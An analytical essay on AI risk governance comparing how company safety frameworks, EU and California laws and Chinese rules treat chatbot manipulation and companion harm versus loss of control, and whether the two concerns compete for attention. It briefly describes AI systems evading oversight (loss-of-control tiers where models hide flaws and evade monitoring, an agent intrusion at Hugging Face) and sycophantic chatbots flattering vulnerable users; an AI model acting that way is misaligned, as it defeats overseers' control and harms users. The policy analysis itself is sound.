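The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, accepts that society has to respond to persuasive AI but denies that this "gets OpenAI off the hook". He had considered the persuasion category one of the framework's merits because other companies' frameworks lacked it. He objects that OpenAI did not even make it a Research Category. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe was more neutral, telling Fortune (2025) that OpenAI may now regard persuasion as a matter for society and regulators, or handle it under its other policies.

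Mowshowitz's narrower complaint is hard to answer. For a Research Category, OpenAI commits only to work on scenarios and measurements and to share summaries of the findings where it can. OpenAI has no reason to avoid that work just because a risk needs a response from society.

OpenAI has a better argument for keeping persuasion out of the top tier, and it made that argument more clearly in 2026. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* argues that monitoring after release suits influence operations better than testing beforehand. The damage from an influence operation depends on who runs it, how many accounts they control and whether people believe them, and laboratory tests don't measure any of these. However, Hackenburg and colleagues found that training could make a model up to 51% more persuasive. A company could measure a change of that size before release, even if it couldn't predict how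 people would use the model.

### What a tier changes inside a company

Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI can't release a model that reaches the "High" level in a tracked category until it judges that the model's safeguards are sufficient. A model at the "Critical" level also needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

These rules led OpenAI to delay training and take on extra computing costs in 2026. In August, OpenAI suspected that its upcoming model Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, and the Hugging Face intrusion had just exposed gaps in its containment. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment and held back its largest planned training run. It also began to monitor all uses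 of Astra that involve tools. If the monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to stop the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating in *Path to Astra*.

Emotional reliance faces much lighter internal rules. In October 2025 OpenAI added it to its baseline tests for future models before release. The test uses more than 1,000 difficult conversations, and another language model checks whether the replies break OpenAI's policies on unhealthy dependence or attachment. In OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, the August 2025 version of GPT-5 scores 0.507 out of 1 and the October version scores 0.976. The scores appear in a table of disallowed content, alongside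 those for hate, extremism and the exposure of personal data.

The rise from 51% to 98% is large, but a chatbot could give an approved answer whenever a user says they prefer it to people and still be so pleasant that the user stops seeing friends. OpenAI also announced no required minimum score. After the GPT-4o episode, it promised to block launches over sycophancy, which may sometimes have the same effect as a minimum score but leaves the decision to the company's judgment.

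OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (September 2026) extended this work with a public benchmark that more than 80 licensed mental health experts helped develop. It covers everyday conversations as well as emergencies. OpenAI is therefore working to reduce companion harm, but through product safety rather than the document under which it can stop a training run.

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. In its announcement, OpenAI gave cyber capabilities, alignment and monitoring as the reasons and did not mention persuasion. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, is organised around sandboxes, alignment tests, monitoring and protection against misuse.

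### Manipulation at Google DeepMind and Anthropic

Five months later, Google DeepMind made the opposite choice to OpenAI. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) classed harmful manipulation, along with cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction, as a form of misuse that could cause severe harm. For each, the company defines a "critical capability level", the minimum capability at which a model would pose a heightened risk of such harm. Before releasing a model that reaches that level, Google DeepMind must prepare a safety case, which is a reasoned, reviewable argument that the company has reduced the risk to an acceptable level.

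That version treated misalignment less strictly than manipulation. Its misalignment levels were "exploratory and intended for illustration only", and Google DeepMind set no criteria for deciding whether the risk was acceptable. On paper, a model that could manipulate people on a large scale had to meet a condition before release, while a model with the potential to undermine human control did not.

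Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) largely closed this gap in April 2026. It added a lower tier, "tracked capability levels", for risks that are significant but not yet severe. One of these levels covers stealth and situational awareness, meaning a model's ability to act unnoticed and understand its own circumstances. A model that reaches it needs a risk assessment before public release and before high-risk use inside the company. Weapons also have a lower level, but manipulation does not. Manipulation has only a critical level, which Google DeepMind (2026) describes as exploratory, so the framework covers it less fully than these other risks.

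Google DeepMind's manipulation category covers only models that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour "in identified high stakes contexts", according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). The framework defines misuse as the work of threat actors. A foreign government that uses a model to sway an election fits this definition, but a companion app that makes lonely customers feel guilty for logging off probably doesn't, because its maker is running the product as intended. OpenAI and Google DeepMind disagree about persuasion, but neither has put ordinary companion harm in its catastrophe framework.

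The third version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in February 2026, has no threshold for manipulation. It focuses on chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems and the automation of research. The policy could cover a model that manipulated Anthropic's employees as a means of sabotage, but it would not cover a user's dependence on Claude. Anthropic studies that problem separately, as in Sharma and colleagues' work on disempowerment.

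### Several levels in one European law

The European Union's AI Act sorts AI by risk, and related kinds of chatbot conduct fall at different levels of it.

| Rule | What it covers | Main duty | In force since | Highest fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 5 | Manipulative or deceptive techniques, and exploitation of age, disability or social situation, that cause or are likely to cause significant harm | Don't do it | February 2025 | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover |
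| Article 55 and the code of practice | Systemic risks from the most capable general-purpose models | Assess and reduce the risk | August 2025 | €15 million or 3% |
| Article 50 | Chatbots that people might mistake for a human | Tell users they are talking to an AI | August 2026 | €15 million or 3% |

For companies, the maximum penalty is usually the higher of the two amounts. The most severe penalty thus applies to manipulating individuals, not to the systemic risks.

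Article 5 is hard to apply to AI companions. A regulator has to show that a technique appreciably impaired someone's ability to make an informed decision, that it led them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and that significant harm followed or was reasonably likely. The hint that kept users in a conversation for an extra 80 seconds wouldn't meet the harm requirement. Years of nightly pressure that cut a teenager off from his friends might, because the act's introductory text recognises harm that accumulates over time.

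The ban covers a technique that distorts behaviour, even if nobody intended it to. But it also refers to "purposefully manipulative" techniques, so lawyers could dispute whether it covers a chatbot that learned to flatter from its users' ratings. Proving that the technique caused the decision would raise the same problems as in the lawsuits over suicides.

Article 50 is easier to enforce but protects users less. A company can comply with a short notice that the user is talking to a machine, and needs no notice if that is obvious. Many companion users already know it. Knox and colleagues reproduce a post in which a Replika user begins, "I know this is an AI, a program", but still feels responsible for its survival.

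The code of practice for general-purpose AI sets out the systemic risks, and companies can voluntarily follow it to show that they comply with the act. Every signatory must assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyber offence, loss of control and harmful manipulation. This puts manipulation on the same level as loss of control, but the code covers only manipulation of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions, so pressure on one lonely user is too small in scale to qualify.

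The code requires signatories to report a death within 10 days of learning that their model was involved, and serious harm to someone's mental or physical health within 15 days. A chatbot-related suicide could therefore trigger a report even though companion harm is not one of the code's four named risks.

OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* partly to meet this code, and it shows how much a place on a legal list achieves. The document lists harmful manipulation beside loss of control, a year after the company had dropped persuasion from its own framework. It then treats the two very differently:

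| | Loss of control | Harmful manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Inability to direct, modify or shut down a model, and serious crimes that it commits autonomously | Influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns |
| Estimate of probability and severity | Yes | Approach at an early stage |
| Risk tiers | Three, from basic deception in contrived tests to evasion that monitoring can't reliably detect | None |
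| Preferred response | Testing against the tiers, with safeguards to match | Mainly monitoring after release |

OpenAI also calls its loss-of-control tiers exploratory, except those for self-improvement, but even an exploratory tier gives evaluators something to test a model against. Tier 2 for loss of control, for example, describes a model that can hide flaws in software from expert reviewers and reliably evade several kinds of monitoring. Manipulation has no tier 2, so evaluators cannot yet find that a model has reached it. European law made OpenAI name manipulation as a risk again, but so far it has not made the company measure that risk. OpenAI (2026) still describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

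In November 2025 the European Parliament passed a non-binding resolution calling for a minimum age of 16 for AI companions and social media, with exceptions where parents consent. The European Commission has been preparing a Digital Fairness Act against manipulative and addictive design in consumer products, which could cover companion apps more directly than the AI Act does. In 2025 Italy's data protection authority used older law to fine the maker of Replika €5 million, partly because the company had no effective way of checking users' ages.

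### Two California laws

In the autumn of 2025, California's governor signed two AI laws within two weeks, and both took effect on 1 January 2026. Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, addresses catastrophic risk from the most advanced models. Senate Bill 243 covers companion chatbots and followed reports of teenagers' suicides after conversations with chatbots.

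| | SB 53 | SB 243 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only for those whose revenue exceeds $500 million | Anyone who offers a companion chatbot to people in California, whatever their size |
| Definition | A catastrophic risk is one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident | A companion chatbot gives human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship |
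| Threshold of harm | More than 50 people or $1 billion | None |
| Main duties | Publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report on each new frontier model, and report critical incidents to the state, usually within 15 days | Prevent content that encourages suicide, refer users at risk to crisis services, and publish the procedure for doing so |
| Extra duties for minors | None | Remind them at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human, and take steps against sexually explicit content |
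| Who enforces it | The attorney general, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation | Injured users, who can claim $1,000 per violation or their actual damages if higher, plus legal fees |

SB 53 mostly regulates what a company writes down, while SB 243 regulates the product. Under SB 53, the developer decides which safeguards its framework contains, and can be penalised for breaking its promises or misleading the public. Under SB 243, a chatbot that lacks a procedure for responding to suicidal users may not operate in California, even if no one has been harmed.

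The companion law, SB 243, could also cost companies more. If a company left out the required reminders for 100,000 teenagers, and each could show an injury and one violation, it would owe at least $100 million in damages. The same company might pay $1 million for failing to publish a report about a model that could help build a weapon. This comparison overstates the likely damages under SB 243, because few of those teenagers could prove that a missing reminder injured them.

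The law also isn't very demanding. The three-hour reminders apply only to users whom the company knows to be minors, and many teenagers give a false age. Knox and colleagues cite an estimate by Common Sense Media, a children's media charity, that 52% of American teenagers interact with AI companions at least a few times a month. A break reminder might help some of them stop sooner, but it doesn't address a companion's flattering or possessive messages. On the day he signed SB 243, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, which would have kept children from using companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harms. He argued that it might amount to a total ban for minors.

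### Thresholds that count one incident at a time

SB 53 applies its threshold of more than 50 deaths to a "single incident", not to a yearly total. Suppose that a chatbot contributes to 720 suicides in a year, as in the earlier calculation. Each follows a different conversation, perhaps months long, with a different person. Each is a separate incident with one death, so the law doesn't treat the total as a catastrophe. An AI-run cyberattack on a hospital that killed 51 patients in one night would qualify.

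Similarly, if AI companions manipulated 5 million people into spending an extra $300 each, those people would lose $1.5 billion in total, but no single incident would cost more than $300.

SB 53 would probably not cover companion harm even if "single incident" were removed from the law. The law also requires the catastrophe to come about in one of a few ways: the model gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or extortion without meaningful human oversight, or evades its developer's or user's control. A chatbot that agrees with a suicidal user for months is unlikely to fit any of these. The same problem would remain if a lawyer argued that a faulty update is one incident however many people it harms. That argument has some basis, since OpenAI's sycophantic update of April 2025 went out to hundreds of millions of people within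 two days.

SB 53 requires developers to report an incident in which they lose control of a frontier model and it kills or injures even one person, but it does not require them to report a suicide that follows an ordinary conversation with a chatbot that worked as designed. OpenAI uses the law's figures in its governance framework, although its summary mentions fatalities but not serious injuries.

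Counting this way is reasonable. Road crashes kill around 40,000 Americans a year, almost none of them in crashes that kill 50. Governments still treat traffic as dangerous, but they manage it through seat belts, licences and liability rather than a law on catastrophes, because frequent small accidents produce statistics and lessons that a sudden disaster doesn't. A law about rare catastrophes has to work before the first one happens, so legislators had good reason to keep it narrow.

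The defence holds only if another law covers the scattered harm and people don't read the threshold as a measure of importance. A company can call a harm "not catastrophic" under SB 53 because it doesn't happen all at once, even if the total harm is large.

OpenAI's threshold of thousands of casualties does not require them to come from a single incident, though its criterion of instantaneous or irremediable harm has a similar effect. Saeri and colleagues' scale puts any risk that kills a million people at the top level, whether or not the deaths come from one event. The same 720 deaths a year could reach OpenAI's numerical threshold within a few years, never reach California's, and rank one level below catastrophic on Saeri and colleagues' scale.

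### Newer rules for companions

China counts users rather than casualties. Its rules on human-like AI services took effect in July 2026. The draft that the Cyberspace Administration of China published in December 2025 shows what regulators were aiming at. It required a government security assessment once a service had 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly ones, which would catch a popular companion before anyone had proved that it hurt people. It would also have required providers to:

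- watch for signs of emotional dependence and step in when they become extreme,
- remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use,
- have a person take over the conversation when someone explicitly mentions suicide, and
- get a guardian's consent before offering emotional companionship to a minor.

These duties go well beyond California's. They also require a company to monitor its users' emotions closely, which could be oppressive in a state that censors what people say to chatbots. The second version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework also discusses loss of control, but it is non-binding guidance.

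US legislators have moved from reminders towards limits on design. Washington State's House Bill 2225, from the 2026 session, targets techniques that prolong a minor's emotional relationship with a chatbot, such as discouraging breaks. De Freitas and colleagues found similar techniques in their audit of farewells. The bill addresses this conduct directly instead of telling users something most of them know. The GUARD Act, which a bipartisan group of US senators introduced in October 2025, would ban AI companions for minors and require companies to verify ages. A ban would prevent some dependence, but it would also remove a source of comfort from lonely teenagers. The experiments on loneliness studied adults, so they can't show which effect would be larger.

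In December 2025, President Donald Trump ordered his advisers to draft a national AI law that would override conflicting state laws, except those that protect children. That exception could cover SB 243's rules for minors, but not SB 53, which deals with catastrophes.

### Strict duties for low-tier harms

A legislature can write rules for AI companions because it knows what the product is, who might be hurt and what the company should do when a user mentions suicide. It knows much less about loss of control. A law could order developers to keep every model under control, but inspectors have no test to confirm compliance, so SB 53 requires plans and reports. Legislators also respond more quickly to children's deaths than to forecasts. Neither reason has much to do with which risk has the larger expected harm.

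The strictness of a rule is therefore poor evidence of how large a danger is, and a company may still have to address a harm that ranks low in its catastrophe framework. OpenAI can leave emotional reliance out of its Preparedness Framework, but if a court considers ChatGPT a companion chatbot, the company still has to remind a 14-year-old user in California every three hours that he isn't talking to a person.

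## Whether attention to one risk reduces attention to the other

California enacted a law on companion chatbots and a law on catastrophic risk within two weeks of each other in 2025, so a legislature can deal with both. Many people nevertheless believe the two risks compete for attention. The familiar version of this claim is that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI already causes. The reverse version is that scandals about teenagers and chatbots draw attention away from catastrophic risk.

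Whether attention to one risk reduces attention to the other depends on how limited that kind of attention is. A mother can start worrying about extinction without worrying less about her son's chatbot. But the two risks can compete for space on a newspaper's front page and for time in a parliamentary committee's hearings. Money and staff are the most limited, at least in the short run, because a dollar or an hour of work spent on one risk can't also be spent on the other.

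### How the claim arose

People were arguing about this before ChatGPT existed. In 2015, some academics and scientists met on the sidelines of a conference at Google to discuss AI's dangers, and one side argued for concentrating on present harms such as bias. People worried about extinction replied that nobody should care about a quarter-point difference in a mortgage rate when humanity's future was at stake. Steven Weber, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, who was there, recalls in Mint's *How Worried Should We Be About AI’s Threat to Humanity?* that he almost expected a fistfight.

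The argument that talk of extinction distracts from existing harms reached a wide public in 2023. That May, hundreds of experts signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI on a par with pandemics and nuclear war. The following month, the editors of Nature objected that doomsday talk encourages nations to race to develop AI and lets a small group of executives dominate the debate, as Swoboda and colleagues recount. The researcher Timnit Gebru called such talk a diversion by people who were investing heavily in AI companies. In October, Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased AI, argued that putting hypothetical harms first shifts money and lawmakers' attention away from existing ones.

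Max Tegmark told reporters, in an article carried by Mint, that companies have an interest in dividing the two camps because a divided opposition makes regulation less likely. Tegmark is president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks.

Fewer prominent people have defended the reverse claim, that attention to present harms reduces attention to extinction risk. Eliezer Yudkowsky has reportedly complained that small present-day issues derailed the effort to stop AI from killing everyone. Some people who share his view argue that those who see a biased or manipulative chatbot as the main problem will fund fixes to that chatbot, and that these fixes do nothing about a system powerful enough to escape control. They also argue that stopping the most dangerous development would give people time to deal with the smaller harms. On this view, the two causes are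 compatible only if preventing extinction takes priority, a condition many campaigners on present harms would reject.

### Effects on individual concern

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the familiar claim that attention to existential risk reduces concern about present harms. They recruited 9,300 people in the United States and 1,500 in Britain for three online experiments between February and June 2024.

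Each experiment had four groups. Three read five headlines with a few opening lines, about either AI's existential risks, its immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or its benefits. The fourth group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real articles in the style of The New York Times to keep the writing style the same across topics.

Participants then rated AI's ability to cause various outcomes, how likely each outcome was within ten years, and how much impact it would have if it happened. The table gives the effect of reading about existential risks. An asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

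| Rating | February 2024 | May 2024 | June 2024 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks (1 to 5) | +0.28* | Not asked | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms (1 to 5) | +0.18* | Not asked | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms (1 to 10) | Not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harms (1 to 10) | Not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

If talk of extinction distracted people, the last three rows would contain negative numbers, but only one does. In May, people who had read about existential risks rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower. After correction, the *p*-value was 0.051, too close to the usual cut-off of 0.05 to be a good reason to dismiss the result. The larger June experiment found no such drop, which is a better reason. However, the June participants were all American, while half of those in May were British, so a distraction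 effect confined to Britain remains possible.

Judging by the positive numbers, stories about extinction seem, if anything, to make people slightly warier of AI in general. In the June experiment, participants in every group, including those who had just read about catastrophe, also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

These results are strong evidence against the idea that people have to stop caring about one AI risk to care about another. They are weaker evidence about the effect of months of news coverage, because participants answered soon after reading a handful of headlines. Participants also rated each risk on its own scale, so they could raise one rating without lowering the other, whereas a senator who spends an afternoon on one risk can't spend it on the other. The immediate harms in the study were mainly things like bias, misinformation and job losses, and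 the researchers finished their fieldwork before the first prominent lawsuits over chatbots and suicide.

Hoes and Gilardi also tested only whether reading about existential risk distracts people from immediate harms. One group read only about immediate harms, so its ratings of existential risk could help test the reverse effect. Their data are public, so another researcher could make that comparison without recruiting anyone.

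*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that a Seismic Foundation survey of more than 10,000 people in five countries found that concern about loss of control had fallen from 67% to 36% in two years, although campaigners were talking about extinction more. The fall alone can't show whether stories about companions displaced the concern, as the reverse claim would suggest, or whether people tired of warnings about something that hadn't happened.

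Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist known for criticizing AI hype, welcomed the experiments and admitted that he had been wrong about distraction. He had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He distinguished the effect on individual opinions, the only one the experiments address, from the effect on the advocacy coalitions that influence policy.

### Worry and attention in other crises

The distraction claim resembles an older hypothesis in psychology, the "finite pool of worry", which holds that people have a limited capacity for worry, so a new threat displaces worry about older ones. Earlier research found that concern about climate change weakened after the 2008 recession. The COVID-19 pandemic let researchers test the idea again with a threat that arrived suddenly and affected almost everyone.

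Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and June 2020. Three of their four measures of how serious people considered climate change did not change significantly, and the fourth fell by only 0.1 on a five-point scale. After three months of lockdown, 55% considered climate change the bigger threat to the world, while 33% chose COVID-19.

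What people talked about changed far more. The share of British tweets containing the word "climate" fell from 0.145% to 0.064%. *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2023) also found that as attention to COVID-19 rose, attention to climate change fell but worry about it didn't. *Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change* (Spisak, State and colleagues, 2022) found that Facebook users in the United States shared 80% fewer links about climate change as the virus spread in spring 2020. Sharing recovered briefly that autumn, during record wildfires.

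Other studies did find less worry. Oleg Smirnov and Pei-Hsun Hsieh report that people tweeted less about climate change, and with less fear and anger, when COVID-19 was at its worst. In Stony Brook Medicine's *Study Shows Pandemic Led to Less Public Concern About Climate Change*, they interpret this as support for the finite pool. But tweets are a doubtful measure of worry, since people who stop posting about a problem may still worry about it. *Cross-crisis effects of COVID-19 on air pollution risk perception and mental stress* offers more direct evidence. People perceived less risk from air pollution during the pandemic, and their lower exposure did not explain the change.

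On balance, a new crisis seems to change what people talk about more reliably than what they fear. If the same is true of AI, parents could remain just as worried about companion chatbots while the news turned to rogue agents. But Evensen and colleagues suggest that climate change had become a permanent concern for many people by 2020, which would explain why the pandemic displaced it less than the recession had. The public has known about the harms of companion chatbots for only a few years, so concern about them may be easier to displace.

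Climate change and a pandemic are also separate subjects, whereas the same reporters and legislative committees often cover every kind of AI risk, which could make the competition for attention worse. *A topic among others*, a study based on interviews with Finnish journalists, describes how newsrooms assign staff to a dominant story and cover it from many angles until journalists and readers tire of it. A reporter sent to cover the Hugging Face intrusion can't spend that week with a bereaved family. But her editor may also want stories about other ways AI companies have failed to control their products, which would bring the lawsuits more coverage. The climate studies can't show which effect is stronger.

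### Summits, searches and bills

In *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models*, Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues (2024) argue that international talks on AI left well-documented harms in a "visibility gap". They reviewed 167 papers and sorted the harms and risks they found into 14 categories. They contrast this research with the UK's AI Safety Summit of November 2023 and the G7's Hiroshima process, which in their view put speculative catastrophes first.

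The summit's programme partly supports them. Three of its four round tables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk, and one covered democracy, rights and fairness. The organisers had explained beforehand that national governments and existing international bodies were better placed to deal with bias and misinformation. This division of work is fair if those governments and bodies do their share.

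The review therefore documents a mismatch between research and diplomacy, but it can't show what the summit would have discussed, or whether it would have happened, if nobody had raised extinction. Companion harm was also fairly marginal among researchers of present harms, which attention to extinction can't fully explain. Many of the reviewed papers dealt with bias, and fewer focused on people's overdependence on AI systems.

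Swoboda and colleagues judge the claim that talk of extinction distracts from present harms "largely unsupported". For the claim to hold, they argue, such talk would have to increase hype and investment, let executives dominate policy debates, help companies steer discussion towards the future, and lead politicians to legislate for systems that don't exist yet. These effects would then have to reduce work on present harms.

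They find little evidence for any of the steps in the distraction claim. ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation for the investment boom. Companies also don't seem able to use future risks to avoid scrutiny of present harms. Google, for example, took Gemini's image generator offline in 2024 after it produced historically inaccurate pictures. The same year, California's governor signed bills on deepfakes but vetoed one on catastrophic risk, the opposite of what the distraction claim predicts. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, issued at the height of the dispute, covered bias, fraud and job losses as well as catastrophic risk.

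Swoboda and colleagues concede some trade-offs. For example, removing biased material from training data might do nothing to prevent an existential catastrophe, so a developer may have to choose between the two kinds of work. One co-author, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which has a stake in the dispute, but the paper's examples are easy to check.

They also cite trend data from 2023, when searches for "AI ethics" and "algorithmic bias" rose after a burst of coverage of extinction that spring, and several critics of the big AI companies gained Twitter followers faster than before. In a simple statistical model, greater interest in existential risk was associated with more searches for the Algorithmic Justice League and fewer about copyright, with no clear effect for most other topics. This is weak evidence, because a new product or scandal could increase several kinds of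 search at once. Present harms might also have gained even more attention if nobody had mentioned extinction.

### Companion cases in the fight over state laws

The best evidence about coalitions comes from the American dispute over preemption, the overriding of state laws by federal law. In 2025 opponents of AI regulation proposed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. It threatened rules on both companions and catastrophic risk, so people who cared about either had a reason to oppose it.

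In *A Preemption Deal Worth Making*, Leicht argues that this unity was easy because the moratorium would have blocked "everyone's favorite idea". He expects it to be much harder to persuade child-safety groups and labour unions to support a specific policy on the most advanced models. To support a bill together, groups have to agree on its contents, which they don't need to do to oppose one.

Child-safety groups kept opposing preemption when it returned in the annual defence bill. A coalition of advocates wrote to President Trump on 5 December 2025 (Institute for Family Studies, *Mr. President, It's Time to Put Kids First in AI Policy*, 2025), describing six months of organising against it and reporting that Republican leaders had agreed to leave it out of the bill. Their success also protected state laws on catastrophic risk, whether or not they intended it to.

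Trump's executive order later that month made an exception for state laws that protect children. Cases involving AI companions had helped make child protection politically hard to attack. The exception showed the limits of the alliance because it gave child-safety groups less reason to defend other state AI laws.

The joint opposition continued after that. In 2026 more than 130 groups wrote to congressional leaders to oppose the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which they said would freeze state regulation for three years. An adviser to Demand Progress, which organised the letter, says in Orlando Advocate's *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill* that AI has "pushed minors towards suicide", and also cites deepfakes and automated decisions about health, jobs and the military. The adviser was using companion harm to argue for states' power to regulate AI in general.

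A conservative group, the Alliance for a Better Future, had used similar cases that March. Axios' *New conservative group launches push for tougher AI rules* (2026) reports that the group brought together conservative organisations and advocates of children's online safety. Its launch video showed parents testifying to Congress about children who were harmed after talking to chatbots, but its demands also covered workers and creators, according to Fox News' *AI risks to kids, workers rising faster than regulation, new group warns*. Its policy council included people from the Heritage Foundation and the Family Policy Alliance, who were unlikely to join a campaign about superintelligence.

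Companion cases could also narrow the debate, because a company facing demands for broad regulation has an interest in offering a limited rule about teenagers instead. OpenAI and Common Sense Media jointly proposed a California ballot measure on chatbots and children. In March 2026 a group of child-safety, civil-society and technology-policy organisations called on OpenAI to withdraw it. One of them, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, objected that the measure's protections were too narrow, that it limited families' ability to sue, and that it let a company write the rules for its own conduct (EPIC 2026).

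People who want strict rules on the most advanced models disagree about whether attention to child safety helps their cause. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, is glad that lawmakers take child safety seriously, but he worries in Transformer's *Why pressure on AI child safety could also address frontier risks* about "a patchwork of different laws targeting different risks in different ways". A law that deals only with attachment to chatbots could leave other dangers unaddressed.

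One answer is to put duties for both risks in a single bill, as the 2026 state bill HB 286 did. *The AI Safety Racket*, in the partisan newsletter Dossier, called the bill's child-safety provisions "window dressing" for rules on large developers that followed California's SB 53. The accusation is one-sided, since a bill can have two purposes. But if voters come to think that campaigners use children as cover, they may trust those campaigners less on both subjects.

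### After the agent incidents

After the Hugging Face intrusion and the other incidents of summer 2026, loss of control took up much more of the debate in Washington. On 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 19 other organisations wrote to the Senate asking for binding government safety standards, mandatory independent audits, and a federal minimum that states could exceed. Common Sense Media and the Institute for Family Studies signed alongside the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. The letter describes advanced AI as a substantial catastrophic risk and "plausibly existential".

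This is the kind of positive agreement that Leicht had expected to be difficult. However, the signatories left "additional child chatbot safety requirements" out of their minimum demands and listed them among other measures that deserve attention. A critic could cite this as a case of concern about catastrophe displacing concern about companion harm, with the child-safety groups' consent. But the choice may simply reflect the letter's purpose, which was to influence a bill on advanced models. Child-safety groups might well have signed because binding standards and audits would give the government more power over the same companies.

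The same week, ten House members from both parties demanded legislation and cited the Hugging Face attack as a warning. According to Common Dreams' *We Cannot Wait for Disaster to Strike*, they included Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, the sponsors of the bill that the 130 groups had opposed. The ten members' letter concentrated on security, critical infrastructure and the economy. A week later, the attorneys general of 23 states made a similar appeal, according to ABC News' *23 states urge Congress to regulate AI* (2026).

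Child protection still attracted wider support. In May, 45 attorneys general had signed a letter against a federal bill that would have weakened state rules for children online, including rules on chatbots. The signers, listed in the New York Attorney General's *Attorney General James Joins Bipartisan Coalition Opposing Federal Legislation*, include the attorneys general of Alabama, Louisiana and Wyoming, who did not join the September appeal. The comparison is imperfect, because the May letter also concerned social media and games, and opposing a federal bill is different from asking for one. But it suggests that stories about children persuade some officials who are not persuaded by stories about rogue agents.

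The older dispute also continued after the incidents. In *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, Wimbish and Dayen (2026) asked why lawmakers should panic when they could use existing laws, and suggested that the companies might be interested in slowing down for financial reasons rather than for safety. The Washington State broadcaster TVW reported that some sceptics still considered doomsday talk a distraction that could lead to rules favouring the largest companies. It also quoted the computer scientist Yann LeCun, who considers centralised control of AI the biggest danger because AI will determine what information people see.

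Sceptics can no longer object that agents have never broken out of a test, but they had other arguments. Someone can accept every fact about the Hugging Face intrusion and still think that Congress should spend its next hearing on chatbots and children. The September letters show that the incidents moved loss of control up the agenda, but not that the time would otherwise have gone to companion harm.

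### Money and staff

Competition should be easiest to see in budgets, but "less money" can mean less than before, a smaller share of the total, or less than a cause would otherwise have received. Suppose a foundation spends its entire $10 million budget on present harms. The next year it spends $11 million on present harms and $5 million on catastrophic risk. Funding for present harms has risen by $1 million, but its share of the budget has fallen from 100% to about 69%. If the foundation would otherwise have spent all $16 million on present harms, that funding is $5 million lower than it would have been. Only this last comparison tests whether one cause took money from the other, and nobody can observe what the foundation would have done.

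The available figures mostly concern the first comparison. In August 2023, a few months after the statement on extinction, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year as its 2021 grant of $570,000 over five years. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on present harms from AI. Foundations can take months to approve a grant, so some of these decisions may predate the dispute. Even so, the funding makes it unlikely that talk of extinction caused an immediate collapse in support. None of this money was specifically for companion harm.

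By 2026, people concerned about chatbots' effects on children were raising their own money. The Alliance for a Better Future expected to spend at least $10 million that year. Much of that probably came from donors interested in family policy, who would have been unlikely to fund research on misaligned agents. New donors like these add to total funding for work on AI risks, whereas a foundation that already funds AI safety may have to choose between the two risks.

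Staff inside AI companies are harder to add quickly. A company can hire more people over a year, but in the week after a break-in it has to rely on its existing specialists, and an engineer who is tracing an intrusion can't also test how a chatbot responds to a dependent user. Companies rarely disclose how many people they assign to each risk. OpenAI put a great deal of effort into containment after the Hugging Face intrusion, yet in September 2026 it published its benchmark for conversations about mental health. Its work on companion harm evidently continued, but the intrusion may have slowed it.
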